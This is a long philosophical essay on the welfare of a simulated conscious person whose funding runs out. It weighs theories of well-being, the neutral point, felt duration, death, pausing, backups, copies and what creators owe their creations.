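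The woman in the grant case has no life outside to go back to. Her life might also be much less of an illusion than life in Nozick's machine. Chalmers argues that a large and stable simulation can contain most of what gives life value, including real emotions, ethical decisions and accomplishments (as described by Schwitzgebel, 2024, in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*). The woman can fail an exam, study harder and pass, whereas Nozick's machine gives you the experience of success whatever you do.

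Chalmers also holds that the objects around her are real. Helton explains the view behind this, called structuralism, in *The Simulation Hypothesis, Social Knowledge, and a Meaningful Life*. On this view, something is a mug because of its pattern of causes and effects, such as holding liquid and being usable for drinking. The woman's mug has that pattern within her world, so it is a real mug and she is right to believe she owns one. She is wrong only about what it is ultimately made of, as everyone was before the discovery of atoms.

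Schwitzgebel objects that a simulation might be far smaller than its inhabitants think. It might contain a single city, or have started only recently, with fossils and old buildings already in place. The woman did live through her childhood, but the institute is unlikely to have simulated the centuries before it. If she becomes a historian, she may spend her career studying wars that nobody fought. A hedonist would say this does her no harm as long as she enjoys the work. The other theories would count it as a serious loss, because she wanted to understand the past and the events she studied never happened.

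Schwitzgebel also argues that suffering is worse if it reflects a creator's cruelty or neglect, just as it is worse for a child to die by murder than by an unforeseeable accident. That is a good reason to condemn the creator, but less clearly a reason to rate the woman's life lower, since an illness hurts her just as much whether or not someone chose to include it.

### Companions with no minds

Chalmers's argument about mugs doesn't extend to friends, who might be mindless figures like Bostrom's shadow-people. Helton argues that being wrong about other minds matters far more than being wrong about objects. If God told you that you know what other people think and feel but know almost nothing about things like shrubs and atoms, you would be shocked, and then probably curious. If God told you instead that you have no idea whether your family and friends feel anything at all, you would be horrified,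 and might wonder whether your life had ever been worth living.

This is strong evidence that we care about other minds, but weaker evidence about the welfare of someone who never learns the truth, because a hedonist can say that the horror comes from being told. If the woman never finds out, a hedonist will rate her life the same whether or not her companions have minds. On the other theories, she loses much of what made her life good if they don't, since she wanted people to love her and nobody did. Her pain remains, though, because grief for a friend hurts whether or not the friend had a mind.

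Giving her conscious companions would solve this problem, but each would be another simulated person whose life might go badly and who would also lose everything when the grant ended.

Helton also suggests that how much a good thing adds to a life may depend on what else the life contains. Salt improves a plain broth but may add nothing to a rich stew. Similarly, knowing about shrubs might give a little meaning to an otherwise empty life and none to a life already full of love and worthwhile work. If so, we can't judge a life by giving each good thing a fixed value and adding up the values. The order of events may matter too. Some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total amount of good and bad.

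### Adding up the grant case

Suppose, despite these doubts, that the institute can give each year a score, where zero means neither good nor bad for her. Of the 30 years it has run, 25 score +2 each. She is seriously ill during the other five, which score −4 each. The 50 years it can't afford to run would have been quieter, at +1 each.

| Way of counting | First 30 years | All 80 years |
|---|---|---|
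| Plain sum | 50 − 20 = +30 | 30 + 50 = +80 |
| Suffering counts three times | 50 − 60 = −10 | −10 + 50 = +40 |
| A life must score above 35 to improve the world | 30 − 35 = −5 | 80 − 35 = +45 |
| Both of these rules | −10 − 35 = −45 | 40 − 35 = +5 |

On the plain sum, it was good to start her life even if it ends at 30. In every other row, it was good only if the institute runs her life for all 80 years. The institute doesn't know in advance whether it will pay for all 80 years or only 30, so its decision depends on the chance of paying for all 80. For the expected score to be positive, that chance must be above 20 percent if suffering counts three times, above 10 percent with the threshold alone, and above 90 percent with both rules.

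The negative scores mean different things. If tripling measures how bad her illness was for her, then −10 means that her 30 years were not worth living. With a threshold, her 30 years were still good for her, at +30, but adding a life with that score doesn't make the world better.

*Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2023) cites the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld's claim that equally intense happiness of the same length would not make up for a period of very intense suffering. Many people would agree, and some might therefore count suffering three times as heavily as happiness. But an institute that does so has to be careful not to count the same thing twice. If a score of −4 for a year of illness means that the simulated person would give up four of her +1 years to avoid it, the score already reflects how terrible she finds the illness, and tripling it would overrule her judgment.

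It also matters whether the weight applies to whole years or to moments. The table triples only years that are bad on balance, but an ordinary year at +1 might contain 3 units of good and 2 of bad. Tripling the bad turns that year into −3, and 50 such years add up to −150. Someone who triples every annoyance will conclude that most ordinary lives are terrible. The weight is much easier to defend if it applies only to intense suffering, as in Mayerfeld's example.

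The problem with the threshold is that it counts against short lives. A girl who lives 17 splendid years at +2 a year scores 34 and falls just below the threshold, while someone who lives 80 barely pleasant years at +0.5 a year scores 40 and passes. A threshold for each year would avoid this, but it would have the same effect as moving the zero point.

### Where zero lies

To add up welfare over the years of a life, we need a scale with a meaningful zero. We can say that Tuesday was ten degrees warmer than Monday, but the sum of the week's Celsius temperatures tells us very little, because zero is just the point at which water freezes. *Better than nothing* describes the common solution, which is to set zero at a neutral life, so that good lives have positive scores and bad lives negative ones.

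People disagree widely about what counts as neutral. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight survey estimates on scales from 0 to 10. They range from 0.56 to 6.05, with an average of 2.82. Much of the disagreement comes from the wording. In one British pilot survey, people asked when life stops being worth living gave an average answer of 1.26, while those asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance gave 5.30.

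The choice of neutral point makes a large difference. Dupret and Plant consider a person who would live 30 more years at 7 out of 10. Those years are worth 60 points if neutral is 5 and 150 if it is 2. In the grant case, moving the neutral point up by one reduces the plain sum to zero, both for the 30 years and for the full 80. Moving it down by one raises the sums to 60 and 160.

Both ends of the range are hard to accept. If neutral is 0, even a life of constant agony can't be bad, because the scale has no lower score. If it is 5, extending the life of anyone who rates it below 5 would be bad. *Global life satisfaction distribution*, which combines survey data from 142 countries, reports that roughly 6 percent of people rate their lives below about 0.95, and between 40 and 50 percent rate theirs below 5. An institute simulating a typical human life would therefore run a small risk of creating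 someone whose life is worse than nothing if neutral is about 0.95, but a risk of nearly one in two if it is 5.

Some philosophers would give every life a higher score, because they think that being alive is good in itself. Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, argues that any such view has one of two implausible implications: either a very long life with no pleasure, knowledge or other goods is better than a good human life, or a very short life of nothing but suffering is worth living. If the first were true, an operator could run an idle mind for thousands of years and claim to have created a life better than a good human one. Lee concludes that life itself is neutral and that only the good and bad things in it count.

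### Worth starting and worth continuing

Benatar points out that "a life worth living" can mean a life worth starting or a life worth continuing, and that we apply different standards to the two. Most people think living without a limb is nowhere near bad enough to make ending one's life worthwhile, but many of them also think it would be better not to create someone who will lack a limb. Benatar thinks no life is worth starting, but many are worth continuing.

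The grant case shows why whether a life was worth starting and whether it is worth continuing can have different answers. When the money runs out, the woman's five years of illness are in the past, and deleting her won't undo them. If suffering counts three times, her life so far comes to −10. Deleting her would leave the total there, while continuing would raise it to +40. So a critic who thinks the institute should never have started her life can consistently urge it to continue her life. Conversely, a woman with 30 wonderful years behind her and only agony ahead has had a life worth starting, but it may no longer be worth continuing.

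Someone who holds the total view can accept all of this without adopting two standards. On that view, every decision depends on the good and bad it can still affect, which for a person aged 30 is the next 50 years. Benatar makes the stronger claim that 50 mostly good years can be reason enough to continue a life but not to start one, because a person who already exists has an interest in going on. A supporter of the total view will reject that distinction, as before.

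### How much a fast life counts

All these sums multiply a score by a number of years, but those years could be counted in subjective time or on the operator's clock. At a thousand times normal speed, an 80-year life would take about 29 days. Most writers on the subject, including Shulman and Bostrom, assume that such a life counts as 80 years because that is how long it feels. Mogensen argues that nobody has a good explanation of why felt duration should matter in itself.

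Believing that a pain was short doesn't make it less bad. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five has still had six minutes of pain. So if felt duration matters, it must be because of something in the experience itself. Mogensen considers two theories of what that could be.

A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped felt like five minutes. On one theory, time seems to slow down like this when our thoughts speed up compared with events around us. Mogensen accepts that the theory may explain the feeling, but doesn't see why a pain of the same intensity would be worse just because one's thoughts were moving faster during it.

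On the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it fills more frames. But a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and a long pain would be worse for it than a short one even though it has no frames. Perhaps the number of frames matters because we are briefly unconscious between them, so more frames leave less time without pain. In that case, the pain is worse because it fills more clock time. This effect is also limited, because if each frame lasts as long as the gap after it, closing all the gaps only doubles the pain, far short of a thousandfold increase.

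The best argument for weighing experiences by their felt duration comes from simulation. Suppose tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, and after her death researchers simulate her whole life several times. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but every run feels exactly the same from within. It seems to follow that each is equally good for the person living it.

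Mogensen replies that we can call the runs indistinguishable only after deciding which moments to compare, and that matching them by felt time assumes the point in dispute. Allowing any matching leads to absurd results. Two minds with almost no memory might feel the same constant pain, one for one second and the other for two. We can pair each moment of the shorter pain with the moment that comes twice as late in the longer one. Neither mind could tell the paired moments apart, yet the longer pain still seems twice as bad.

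This is a good objection to the general principle that experiences are equally bad if nobody can tell them apart, but it is less convincing in Simone's case. Nothing changes in the mind with constant pain, so only time can differ. Simone's runs contain the same thoughts, conversations and griefs, and it is hard to believe that her life would have been better on a slower computer.

If clock time is what counts, an 80-year life run at a thousand times normal speed would be worth 0.08 units instead of 80, and an operator could double the value of a happy life by halving the computer's speed. One reply is that a slower processor mostly waits longer between steps. If the simulated person feels nothing during the waits, the slow run contains no more experience than the fast one. Mogensen doesn't insist on clock time, and takes seriously the possibility that neither clock time nor subjective time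 is fundamental.

An operator who has to act before anyone settles this question can at least be cautious about pain. If the simulation runs faster than a brain, the operator can count pain in subjective time, so that a fault left uncorrected over a weekend counts as years of agony. If it runs 65 times slower than a brain, the operator can allow for the possibility that one felt hour of pain may really be 65 hours of it.

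### Who decides the score

The woman herself is the obvious person to ask, but her judgment of her life depends on memory, which can be misleading. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a second trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed slightly but still hurt. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial. We tend to remember an experience by its worst moment and its end, and *Supplementing memory with experience sampling* points out that people who rely on such memories will keep choosing the option with more suffering. Similarly, the woman might remember a long illness that faded slowly as less bad than a shorter one that ended suddenly.

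A simulated person's verdict on her life could be valuable evidence of her welfare, even if it doesn't settle the matter. Someone might answer that her overall satisfaction is her welfare, so she can't be mistaken about it. *Life satisfaction theories* argues that this is really a desire theory about one's life as a whole, and that such theories are implausible.

Researchers can reduce the problem of memory by asking people at random times during the day how they feel. Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's description of an unpublished study by Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene. They asked 8,500 people at random moments whether they would jump to the end of what they were doing if it still got done and skipping had no bad consequences. Someone making tea, for example, could blink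 and find themselves drinking it. Participants would have skipped 40 percent of their lives. Their bad experiences canceled out nearly 60 percent of the good ones, and for more than a tenth of participants the bad outweighed the good.

These figures may be too optimistic, because the sample was wealthier and better educated than average and left out groups such as prisoners. But wanting to skip an hour doesn't show that the hour is worse than nothing. People might skip a mildly pleasant train ride because they are impatient for the evening. They might also skip hours they would later be glad to have lived, such as a difficult conversation with a dying parent. A hedonist will trust people's answer at the time. Someone who thinks understanding or love adds to a life will give their later answer more weight.

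An operator could collect much more data than any survey, because a computer can record the woman's internal states at every moment without interrupting her. But the institute would still need a way to turn those states into scores, and it would have to base this largely on what she says about how she feels.

The institute can also change her, and whether this improves her life depends on what it changes. If it alters only what she says, so that she calls every day wonderful, her life is no better. If it raises her mood, a hedonist should accept that she is better off. The pleasure being engineered isn't a serious objection, since antidepressants can also produce real happiness. But a patient who recovers from depression can still be sad when a friend dies. If the woman would feel equally content whether her friends lived or died, we could learn very little from her contentment about how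 the rest of her life is going, and on an objective list theory it would add little value to her life.

The institute might instead change her desires until she wanted only what she already had. This would give her no more than the monastery gave the orphan, and it would remove her reason to look for anything better, yet it would be a great success under a theory that counts every satisfied desire. If she would reject the change once she understood it, her later satisfaction is poor evidence that it was good for her.

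The institute also has a financial interest in the result. A high score helps it justify creating her when it applies for the grant, and a low score for her remaining years makes it easier to stop once the money runs out. The same data could support either score, because moving the neutral point up by one reduces her 50 quiet years from +50 to zero. That is a strong reason to have someone outside the institute choose the scale before the program starts, and to keep it fixed afterwards.

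## Whether stopping a simulation harms the person in it

Suppose an outsider has set the scale, and each of the woman's next 50 years scores +1. If the institute deletes her at 30, the world loses 50 units of good. It is less obvious that she loses anything, because she never learns of the decision and afterwards she no longer exists to miss those years.

### Epicurus and the painless stop

The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), in its July 2026 revision, reconstructs the argument. A shortened version goes like this:

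1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad.
2. Being dead is not an experience.
3. Anything that isn't an experience is bad for her only if it causes her to have bad ones.
4. Being dead causes her no experiences.
5. So being dead is not bad for her.

Epicurus's argument allows that dying can be bad, since people often feel it happening. But a computer can stop between two steps of a program, so the simulated woman would notice nothing, even if she were halfway through a sentence. Deleting her without warning is about as clear an example as possible of the death Epicurus considered harmless, whereas telling her the date might fill her last weeks with fear.

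The third step is the weak one. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, even if it gives no pleasure. Similarly, a drug that makes a woman sleep through her daughter's wedding is bad for her because it deprives her of joy. A hedonist can accept both judgments and conclude that death is bad when it prevents pleasure. Epicurus's defenders can reply that the drugged woman wakes up and so exists to be worse off, while the deleted woman no longer exists. But by that reasoning, painlessly killing the institute's director in her sleep wouldn't harm her either, and few people will accept that.

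### The fifty years she loses

According to the *deprivation account*, death is bad for a person because of the good life it takes away. Nagel's *Death* (1970) is the classic defence of this account. The usual measure of the harm is the difference in value between the life someone has and the life she would otherwise have had. By that measure, deletion at 30 deprives the woman of all 50 units.

Nagel argues that a loss can be terrible even if the person never minds it. Suppose a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian meets all his needs. He is happy, and nobody pitied him when he was in much the same condition at three months old. We pity him now because of the person he was and the life he could be living. The woman likewise loses the life she could be living, though deletion leaves no contented patient behind.

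The comparison depends on what "otherwise" means. Suppose the institute deletes her on Monday, and the electricity company would have cut the power on Friday. If "otherwise" means what would actually have happened, the institute deprived her of four days. But it would be odd to say that her death is hardly a misfortune because she would have died on Friday anyway. To see how much she has lost, we have to compare her death with the life she could have had if somebody had kept the program running.

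Nagel asks how real a possibility must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. Keats died at 25 and Tolstoy at 82, and we call only the first death tragic, perhaps because nobody could expect Tolstoy to live much longer. A simulated woman has no natural lifespan, and the figure of 80 years comes from a grant proposal. Bradley and Saad point out that if an emulation could live indefinitely, or enjoy greater goods than we can, death would plausibly deprive her of much more than it deprives a typical human, provided nobody was otherwise mistreating her. The institute may reply that nobody was going to pay for a thousand years. Nagel suspects that this kind of answer proves little, because people experience their own futures as open-ended, and a limit that everyone faces may still be a tragedy for each of them.

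The account also has to explain why we don't mind having been born late. The Roman poet Lucretius observed that nobody is troubled by the eternity before their birth, and inferred that the eternity after death shouldn't trouble us either. Nagel answers that a later death would give us more life, but nobody could have been born much earlier, because an earlier child would have been someone else. This answer doesn't work for the woman. Her starting state is a file, so if the grant ends on a fixed date, running the same file ten years sooner would have given her 40 years instead of 30. By the same arithmetic, the late start deprived her of ten years. Hardly anyone would feel the same about those ten years as about the 50 ahead of her. Nagel concedes the difficulty when he discusses Nozick's fantasy of people who hatch from spores that could have hatched thousands of years earlier. He concludes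 that lost possibilities don't fully explain why we dread having no future.

### Weak ties to a future self

Many people think it is worse to die at 30 than in the first week of life. If only lost years mattered, the reverse would be true, and the worst time to delete the woman would have been just after the start, when she had all 80 years ahead of her. McMahan uses *time-relative interests* to explain why many people see the earlier death as less bad. A person's stake in a future good depends on the size of the good and on how closely her present self is connected to the self who would enjoy it. These connections include memories, plans and a settled character, and a newborn has almost none of them.

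Invented weights can illustrate the effect. Suppose the 30-year-old's ties to the next ten years have full strength, her ties to the following 20 years have half strength, and her ties to the last 20 have a quarter. Her interest in going on is then 10 + 10 + 5 = 25, half of the 50 that the deprivation account gives. A newborn would lose 80 good years, but if her ties to them have a tenth of full strength, her interest is 8.

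This matches common judgments about infants better than the plain deprivation account does. But an operator could exploit it. If the institute erased the woman's memories every night and kept her from forming plans, she would have few ties to her future self, and deleting her would seem to harm her little. A defender can rightly say that erasing those ties was itself a serious harm, but it would still be strange if this first wrong made the second nearly harmless. McMahan avoids part of this problem by denying that the wrongness of killing an adult depends on how much she would lose.

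### A right to live

A murderer who kills a patient with a week to live takes far less from the victim than one who kills a healthy child. Both killings are still murder in law, and most people would say that the patient had the same right not to be killed as the child. In 1972, the philosopher Michael Tooley argued that a being has a right to live only if it can think of itself as continuing through time and want to continue. The woman in the grant case easily meets this condition at 30, although she would not have met it as an infant. Someone who agrees with Epicurus that death is harmless could still accept such a right, because a right can be violated without harm, as when a trespasser enters a home but damages nothing.

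Bradley and Saad apply ordinary morality about killing to Emma, an emulation that a company develops by trial and error. They argue that the company destroys many distinct people, because it deletes whole copies. The company might plead self-defence, since an emulation with the wrong goals could be dangerous. But many of the copies are too confused to threaten anyone when it destroys them. Destroying the competent ones is like assassinating innocent scientists because of what they might do with their abilities, and the company itself created the danger. Its best defence is that it has treated the copies so badly that living on would be worse for them than deletion, but this does not clear it of wrongdoing. The institute has neither excuse, because the woman is harmless and her life is good.

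In March 2001, two members of an internet mailing list disagreed about what an operator owes the conscious people in a simulation, in a thread called "How To Live In A Simulation". Other members had objected to running conscious people for one's own purposes and then getting rid of them. Corbin (2001) replied that an operator may run a simulation at any speed or shut it down, and that the only moral rule is "Don't ever be cruel". Yudkowsky (2001) answered that "Every conscious being is a citizen". On this view, nobody may use a conscious person in the program for their own purposes without her consent, or force her to stay in the simulation or even speak to its creator. Having made her gives the creator no more right to command her than she has to command the creator.

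Corbin's rule has the same difficulty as Epicurus's argument. A painless killing is not cruel in any ordinary sense, so if cruelty were the only wrong, we could painlessly kill one another too. If Corbin would forbid that, he needs a reason why simulated people are different, and he doesn't give one in his message. Yudkowsky's rule treats everyone alike and forbids an operator to delete the woman for convenience. But a right against coercion doesn't obviously include a right to someone else's electricity, so the rule leaves open who must pay to keep her simulation running.

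### Replacing her with someone else

On the total view, 50 good years for a new woman would make up for the 50 that the first one loses. Philosophers call this the *replaceability argument*, and it comes mainly from debates about farming. If a farmer painlessly kills a happy hen and raises an equally happy one in her place, total happiness stays the same. Peter Singer has defended a version of the argument for animals with no sense of their own future, but not for people with plans, since another person's success doesn't complete the plans someone leaves unfinished when she dies.

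Supporters of the total view usually object to replacing people because of the side effects, such as grief among friends and fear among everyone else. Stopping a simulation may have no such effects. If the institute stops the woman's whole world at once, nobody inside is left to grieve, and people outside need never find out. This makes the case a harder test for the total view than a murder in a human city.

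A supporter can admit that deletion harms the first woman and still hold that the two outcomes are equally good, just as a theft can harm its victim without changing the total amount of money. This position is consistent, but it gives her loss no special weight once a replacement is ready. People who find that unacceptable can add a right to live, or give extra weight to those who already exist. The argument excuses a deletion only if the second life takes place. In the grant case, nobody will live the 50 years because the institute has run out of money.

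### Pausing and slowing down

How a life is stopped matters more for a simulated person than for a biological one, because a computer can do several things to her that no one can do to a human body. The table shows what the woman at 30 would lose from each. It omits Epicurus's view that none of them harms her as long as she feels nothing.

| What the operator does | Deprivation account | Time-relative interests | Right to live |
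|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses her | Nothing, if she still gets her 50 years | Nothing, for the same reason | Respected |
| Slows her down | Only the years she never reaches | The same years, discounted | Respected, unless the slowing amounts to a stop |
| Archives her | 50 years, if nobody restarts her | The same years, discounted | Depends on whether a restart brings her back |
| Returns her to an earlier state | Perhaps nothing in total | Whatever depended on the erased years | Depends on how far back she goes |
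| Deletes one of two copies | 50 years, if the copies are two people | Little at first, more as they grow apart | Violated, if the copies are two people |
| Deletes the last copy | 50 years | 50 years, discounted | Violated |

Nagel sees little harm in pausing a life. If doctors could freeze people without shortening their conscious lives, he argues, we would have no reason to pity those "temporarily out of circulation". To the person frozen, a gap of 300 years would feel like a sudden change of scene. The main problems would be social, because friends might have died and the language might have changed. The woman avoids these problems if the institute pauses her whole world with her. If it pauses only her, she could wake to find that her children are older than she is.

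Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reach a similar conclusion about the law. They suppose that some future AI systems are legal persons with a right to go on existing. Permanently deleting such a system would violate that right, but suspending it with its full state intact would restrict only its liberty, as governments already do to people through quarantine and detention. They note that the comparison with people is imperfect, because a prisoner lives through the sentence and loses that part of life. They add that a digital system constantly pauses between clock cycles, so switching it off only makes one pause longer. The objection about liberty is weaker still in a sealed simulation, because the woman's world stops when she does and she misses nothing in it.

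Slowing a simulated person down looks equally harmless, and Corbin offered it as an alternative to list members who were squeamish about shutting people off. An operator who has lost interest could give the simulated people one second of life after 1,000 years, the next after 2,000 more, the third after 3,000 more, and so on. The *n*th second would come after a total of 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 years.

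| Life the woman has had since the slowing began | Years on the operator's clock |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 |
| 1 minute | 1.83 million |
| 1 hour | 6.5 billion |
| 50 years | About 1.2 × 10²¹ |

Corbin is right that the total run time has no upper limit. (If the operator instead ran her for one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, she would never get more than two seconds.) On a computer that lasted forever, she would therefore eventually live all 50 years and notice no interruption. But a computer that lasts 10,000 years would give her four seconds, and the Sun will probably burn out before she completes an hour. On the deprivation account, an operator who adopts this schedule takes almost everything from her that deletion would take, whereas slowing her to half speed takes nothing from her if the operator keeps the computer running for twice as long.

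### Storing her in an archive

Archiving a simulation pauses it with no date set for restarting it. Nagel remarks that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying 20 years later without waking. By the same reasoning, being archived and never restarted is as bad for the woman as being deleted. Archiving is valuable to her only because she might be restarted. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone will restart her and let her live out her 50 years, archiving leaves her with five more years on average, 45 fewer than if the simulation had kept running.

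Suppose the disk slowly decays in a storeroom. The woman presumably dies when the data becomes unreadable, but nothing happens in her life at that moment, and she may have been paused for a century by then. Nagel thinks we don't need to find a date for this kind of misfortune. It is enough that her life is over and will never resume.

All this assumes that the person who wakes from the archive is the woman herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two cases that suggest different answers. In the first, a frozen embryo isn't dead, because it keeps the capacity to live once warmed. In the second, a machine takes you apart, stores your atoms and later puts them back as they were. You would not be alive while your atoms were in storage, and it is far from obvious that the reassembled person would be you. A program that stays frozen in a computer's memory seems more like the embryo,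 while one that an operator copies to disk, wipes from the machine and rebuilds years later on new hardware is closer to the stored atoms.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) proposes that a possible subject of experience is a physically continuing process that has to live with the consequences of its own earlier choices. Rebuilding a process from saved data preserves its computational state but breaks that continuity, so on this theory the rebuilt process would be a new subject. In Khadangi's experiments with language models, saved copies behaved exactly like the originals under matched conditions. These results can't show whether anyone would have survived, because the theory counts rebuilding as a break in continuity by definition.

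Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, take nearly the opposite view. They hold that a self is the same if its memories, beliefs and goals are similar enough and play the same roles in guiding what it does, whatever its physical history. On that view, even a restart on a different machine brings her back. The disagreement gives a cautious operator a reason to prefer a short pause on the same machine to a full rebuild, but no reason to delete the archive, which may be her only chance of being brought back.

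### Returning her to an earlier state

An archive can also be out of date. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) imagines Shriya, a conscious AI with a robot body who makes a backup once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup. To her, it seems she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She has lost some memories and must retake a knitting course, which seems more like losing progress in a video game than like death.

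If the backup had been made ten years before the accident, the loss would be much greater. If it came from the age of five, the restored child would probably grow into a very different person, and the accident would be much more like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests that death might be a matter of degree. The obligation to keep a promise seems to vary in the same way. If Shriya agreed in July to give lectures in China, the new Shriya should perhaps honour the agreement after losing five months, but perhaps not after losing five years, and a restored child would presumably have no obligation to give them.

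The deprivation account works badly in these cases if it only adds up years. Suppose the institute stops the woman at 30, finds new money, and restarts her from a state it saved when she was 25. She then lives to 80. The program has run 30 years of her life and then another 55, so by simple addition she has gained five years. But she has lost the friend she made at 27, the skills she learned at 29, and any plans she formed in those years. McMahan's account works better because it measures how far the 30-year-old's concerns carry over to the person who wakes up. Nagel's patient is a more extreme example of this kind of loss, an adult left by a catastrophe with the mind of a happy infant.

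The woman may also not be the only person affected. If she had a conscious child at 28 and the institute returns her whole world to its state three years earlier, the child vanishes. Unlike the mother, the child has no earlier self to go back to, and small changes after the restart could lead to the birth of a different child or none. Resetting the world therefore kills everyone born during those years, even if the operator thinks of it as undoing a few years.

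Frequent short returns to an earlier state are a different danger. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company finds that Emma does her best office work when she thinks she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday, so it keeps returning her to that state. Each return may erase only a day, which seems trivial. But an operator who did this daily for 50 years would run the same day more than 18,000 times, and Emma would never live beyond it. A hedonist might count this as 50 years of contented work, but anyone who values finishing things or growing older with friends will say that the daily returns took away her future.

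A person might choose to return to an earlier version of herself. Schwitzgebel imagines that the restored Shriya becomes deeply depressed and ends her life so that an earlier, happier version can try again. He asks whether that is suicide. If only a few weeks separate the two versions, it looks more like a drastic treatment, though a doctor would still need her consent.

### Deleting one of two copies

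Suppose the institute copies the woman at 30, runs both copies, and deletes one a moment later. Yoshizawa and Kanai argue that two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, so deleting one need not frustrate those interests, because her projects continue in the other. As the copies live different lives, each gains memories and goals that the other lacks, and the harm of deleting either one grows. Yoshizawa and Kanai allow two exceptions: a copy may care about her own continuation in particular, and each copy may count separately if welfare depends on experience.

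The second exception matters a lot for the woman because she is conscious. If Bostrom is right that two identical brains have two streams of experience, deleting a copy removes 50 years of good experience from the world, even if she has an exact double. But that doesn't settle whether the deleted copy has lost her future. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection with a later person, and that one person can have this connection with two successors. Karnofsky's *What counts as death?* applies the same basic idea to digital people. A copy who has existed for one minute is psychologically connected with her double through everything except that minute's experiences.

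This makes deleting a copy much like restoring an old backup. If the police wanted to punish the restored Shriya for a crime from the months she lost, she could compare her case to one in which her March backup was installed in a second body straight away. Nobody would blame the second Shriya for what the first did in July, and a delay before installation shouldn't change that. The same reasoning applies to harm. Whether the backup is installed immediately or after the accident, the person who ends in August leaves a survivor who shares her life up to March and nothing since. So anyone who thinks Shriya lost only five months in the accident should say something similar about deleting a copy five months after the split. Many people won't want to, perhaps because they can picture the two copies side by side, with one begging the operator to stop. If their reaction is right, Shriya died in August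 and a very similar woman took over her life.

Deleting a copy that has never run is easier to judge. One participant in a mailing-list exchange headed *Can I kill a Copy?* calls it destroying a backup rather than a running consciousness. Deletion can still wrong the person whose backup it is. If a villain secretly deletes Shriya's backup, he exposes her to permanent death, and Schwitzgebel thinks he has wronged her even if she never needs the backup and never finds out.

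Backups could also change whom we rescue. Schwitzgebel says firefighters should probably save two ordinary humans before two AI neighbours whose backups are seven months old. The answer is less clear if the backups are ten years old. But if rescuers always put irreplaceable humans first, the AI neighbours would have weaker claims to protection simply because they had taken precautions.

### Deleting the last copy

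In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) bases a moral rule on this difference. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. The destruction is worse if what is lost is more valuable, took longer to create or is harder to replace. Under this rule, deleting an emulation is at worst like damaging property if other copies exist. Deleting the last copy should count as murder, because it deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. Aaronson also conjectures that quantum physics may make it impossible to copy a biological brain exactly. If so, every human is the only copy, and killing one could be worse than deleting a backed-up emulation, even if being biological carries no moral weight in itself.

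An advantage of Aaronson's rule is that people can follow it without knowing whether an emulation is conscious. But it treats the loss to everyone else as the main wrong. The woman lives in a sealed world, and the institute may already have recorded everything she thought. If it keeps the recordings and deletes her, society loses little knowledge, but she still loses 50 years. Under the rule, archiving her for ever also counts as destroying nothing, although Nagel's coma case suggests that this is as bad for her as death. The rule therefore gives a good reason to keep a copy of her, but it doesn't adequately explain why she would want someone to run it.

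It can also be hard to tell which copy is the last. If the woman's world is closed and the institute has kept her starting file and the random numbers the program used, running the program again would produce the same woman at 30, with the same memories. In Aaronson's terms, the institute hasn't destroyed her irreversibly until it deletes those files too. But bringing her back this way would mean running all 30 years again, including the five years of illness, and if every run has experiences of its own, somebody would suffer that illness again.

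## What the operator owes when the money runs out

In Stanisław Lem's story "Non Serviam" (1971), Professor Dobb has kept a simulated world running for eight years, and he expects his university to make him switch it off one day because of the electricity bills. The inhabitants, called personoids, have language, emotions and rival philosophies, and at least 2,000 years of their history have passed. Dobb intends to put off the end for as long as he can. He thinks researchers like him are doubly responsible for the personoids, because they create them and then confine them within an experiment.

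Dobb's world was short of resources long before money became a concern. The personoids reproduce by dividing, but the computer can hold only a hundred of them, so the experimenters have repeatedly "liquidated" the surplus over 300 generations. The imaginary reviewer mentions these deaths only in passing.

*Reinstalling Eden* (Schwitzgebel and Bakker, 2013) is a story about a man who starts with one simulated woman, Eve, and ends up with three million happy islanders. He pays for them by cashing in his investments and emptying his children's college fund. When a virus gets into his computer, he saves them with the money he had set aside for his kidney treatments, and leaves them to a friend. The friend cares less about happiness than he did, but reinstalls the islanders and gives them science. They discover what they are and begin to rewrite their own minds. The friend wants to shut down the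 simulation, or at least return the islanders to their innocent state, but can't bring himself to do that to millions of sentient beings.

### Why a maker owes more than a stranger

By ordinary standards, a stranger does nothing wrong by declining to spend $1 million a year to keep the woman in the grant case alive. So if the institute wrongs her merely by stopping its payments, it must owe her something that strangers don't.

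Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that creating a mind gives its creator duties toward it. They imagine a robot with a mind like ours that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests, and the owner replies that it should be thankful for the time it has had, since it owes its life to him. Some people defend eating humanely raised beef in a similar way. They argue that the rancher would never have raised the steer except to kill it, and that its life was good overall, so it has nothing to resent.

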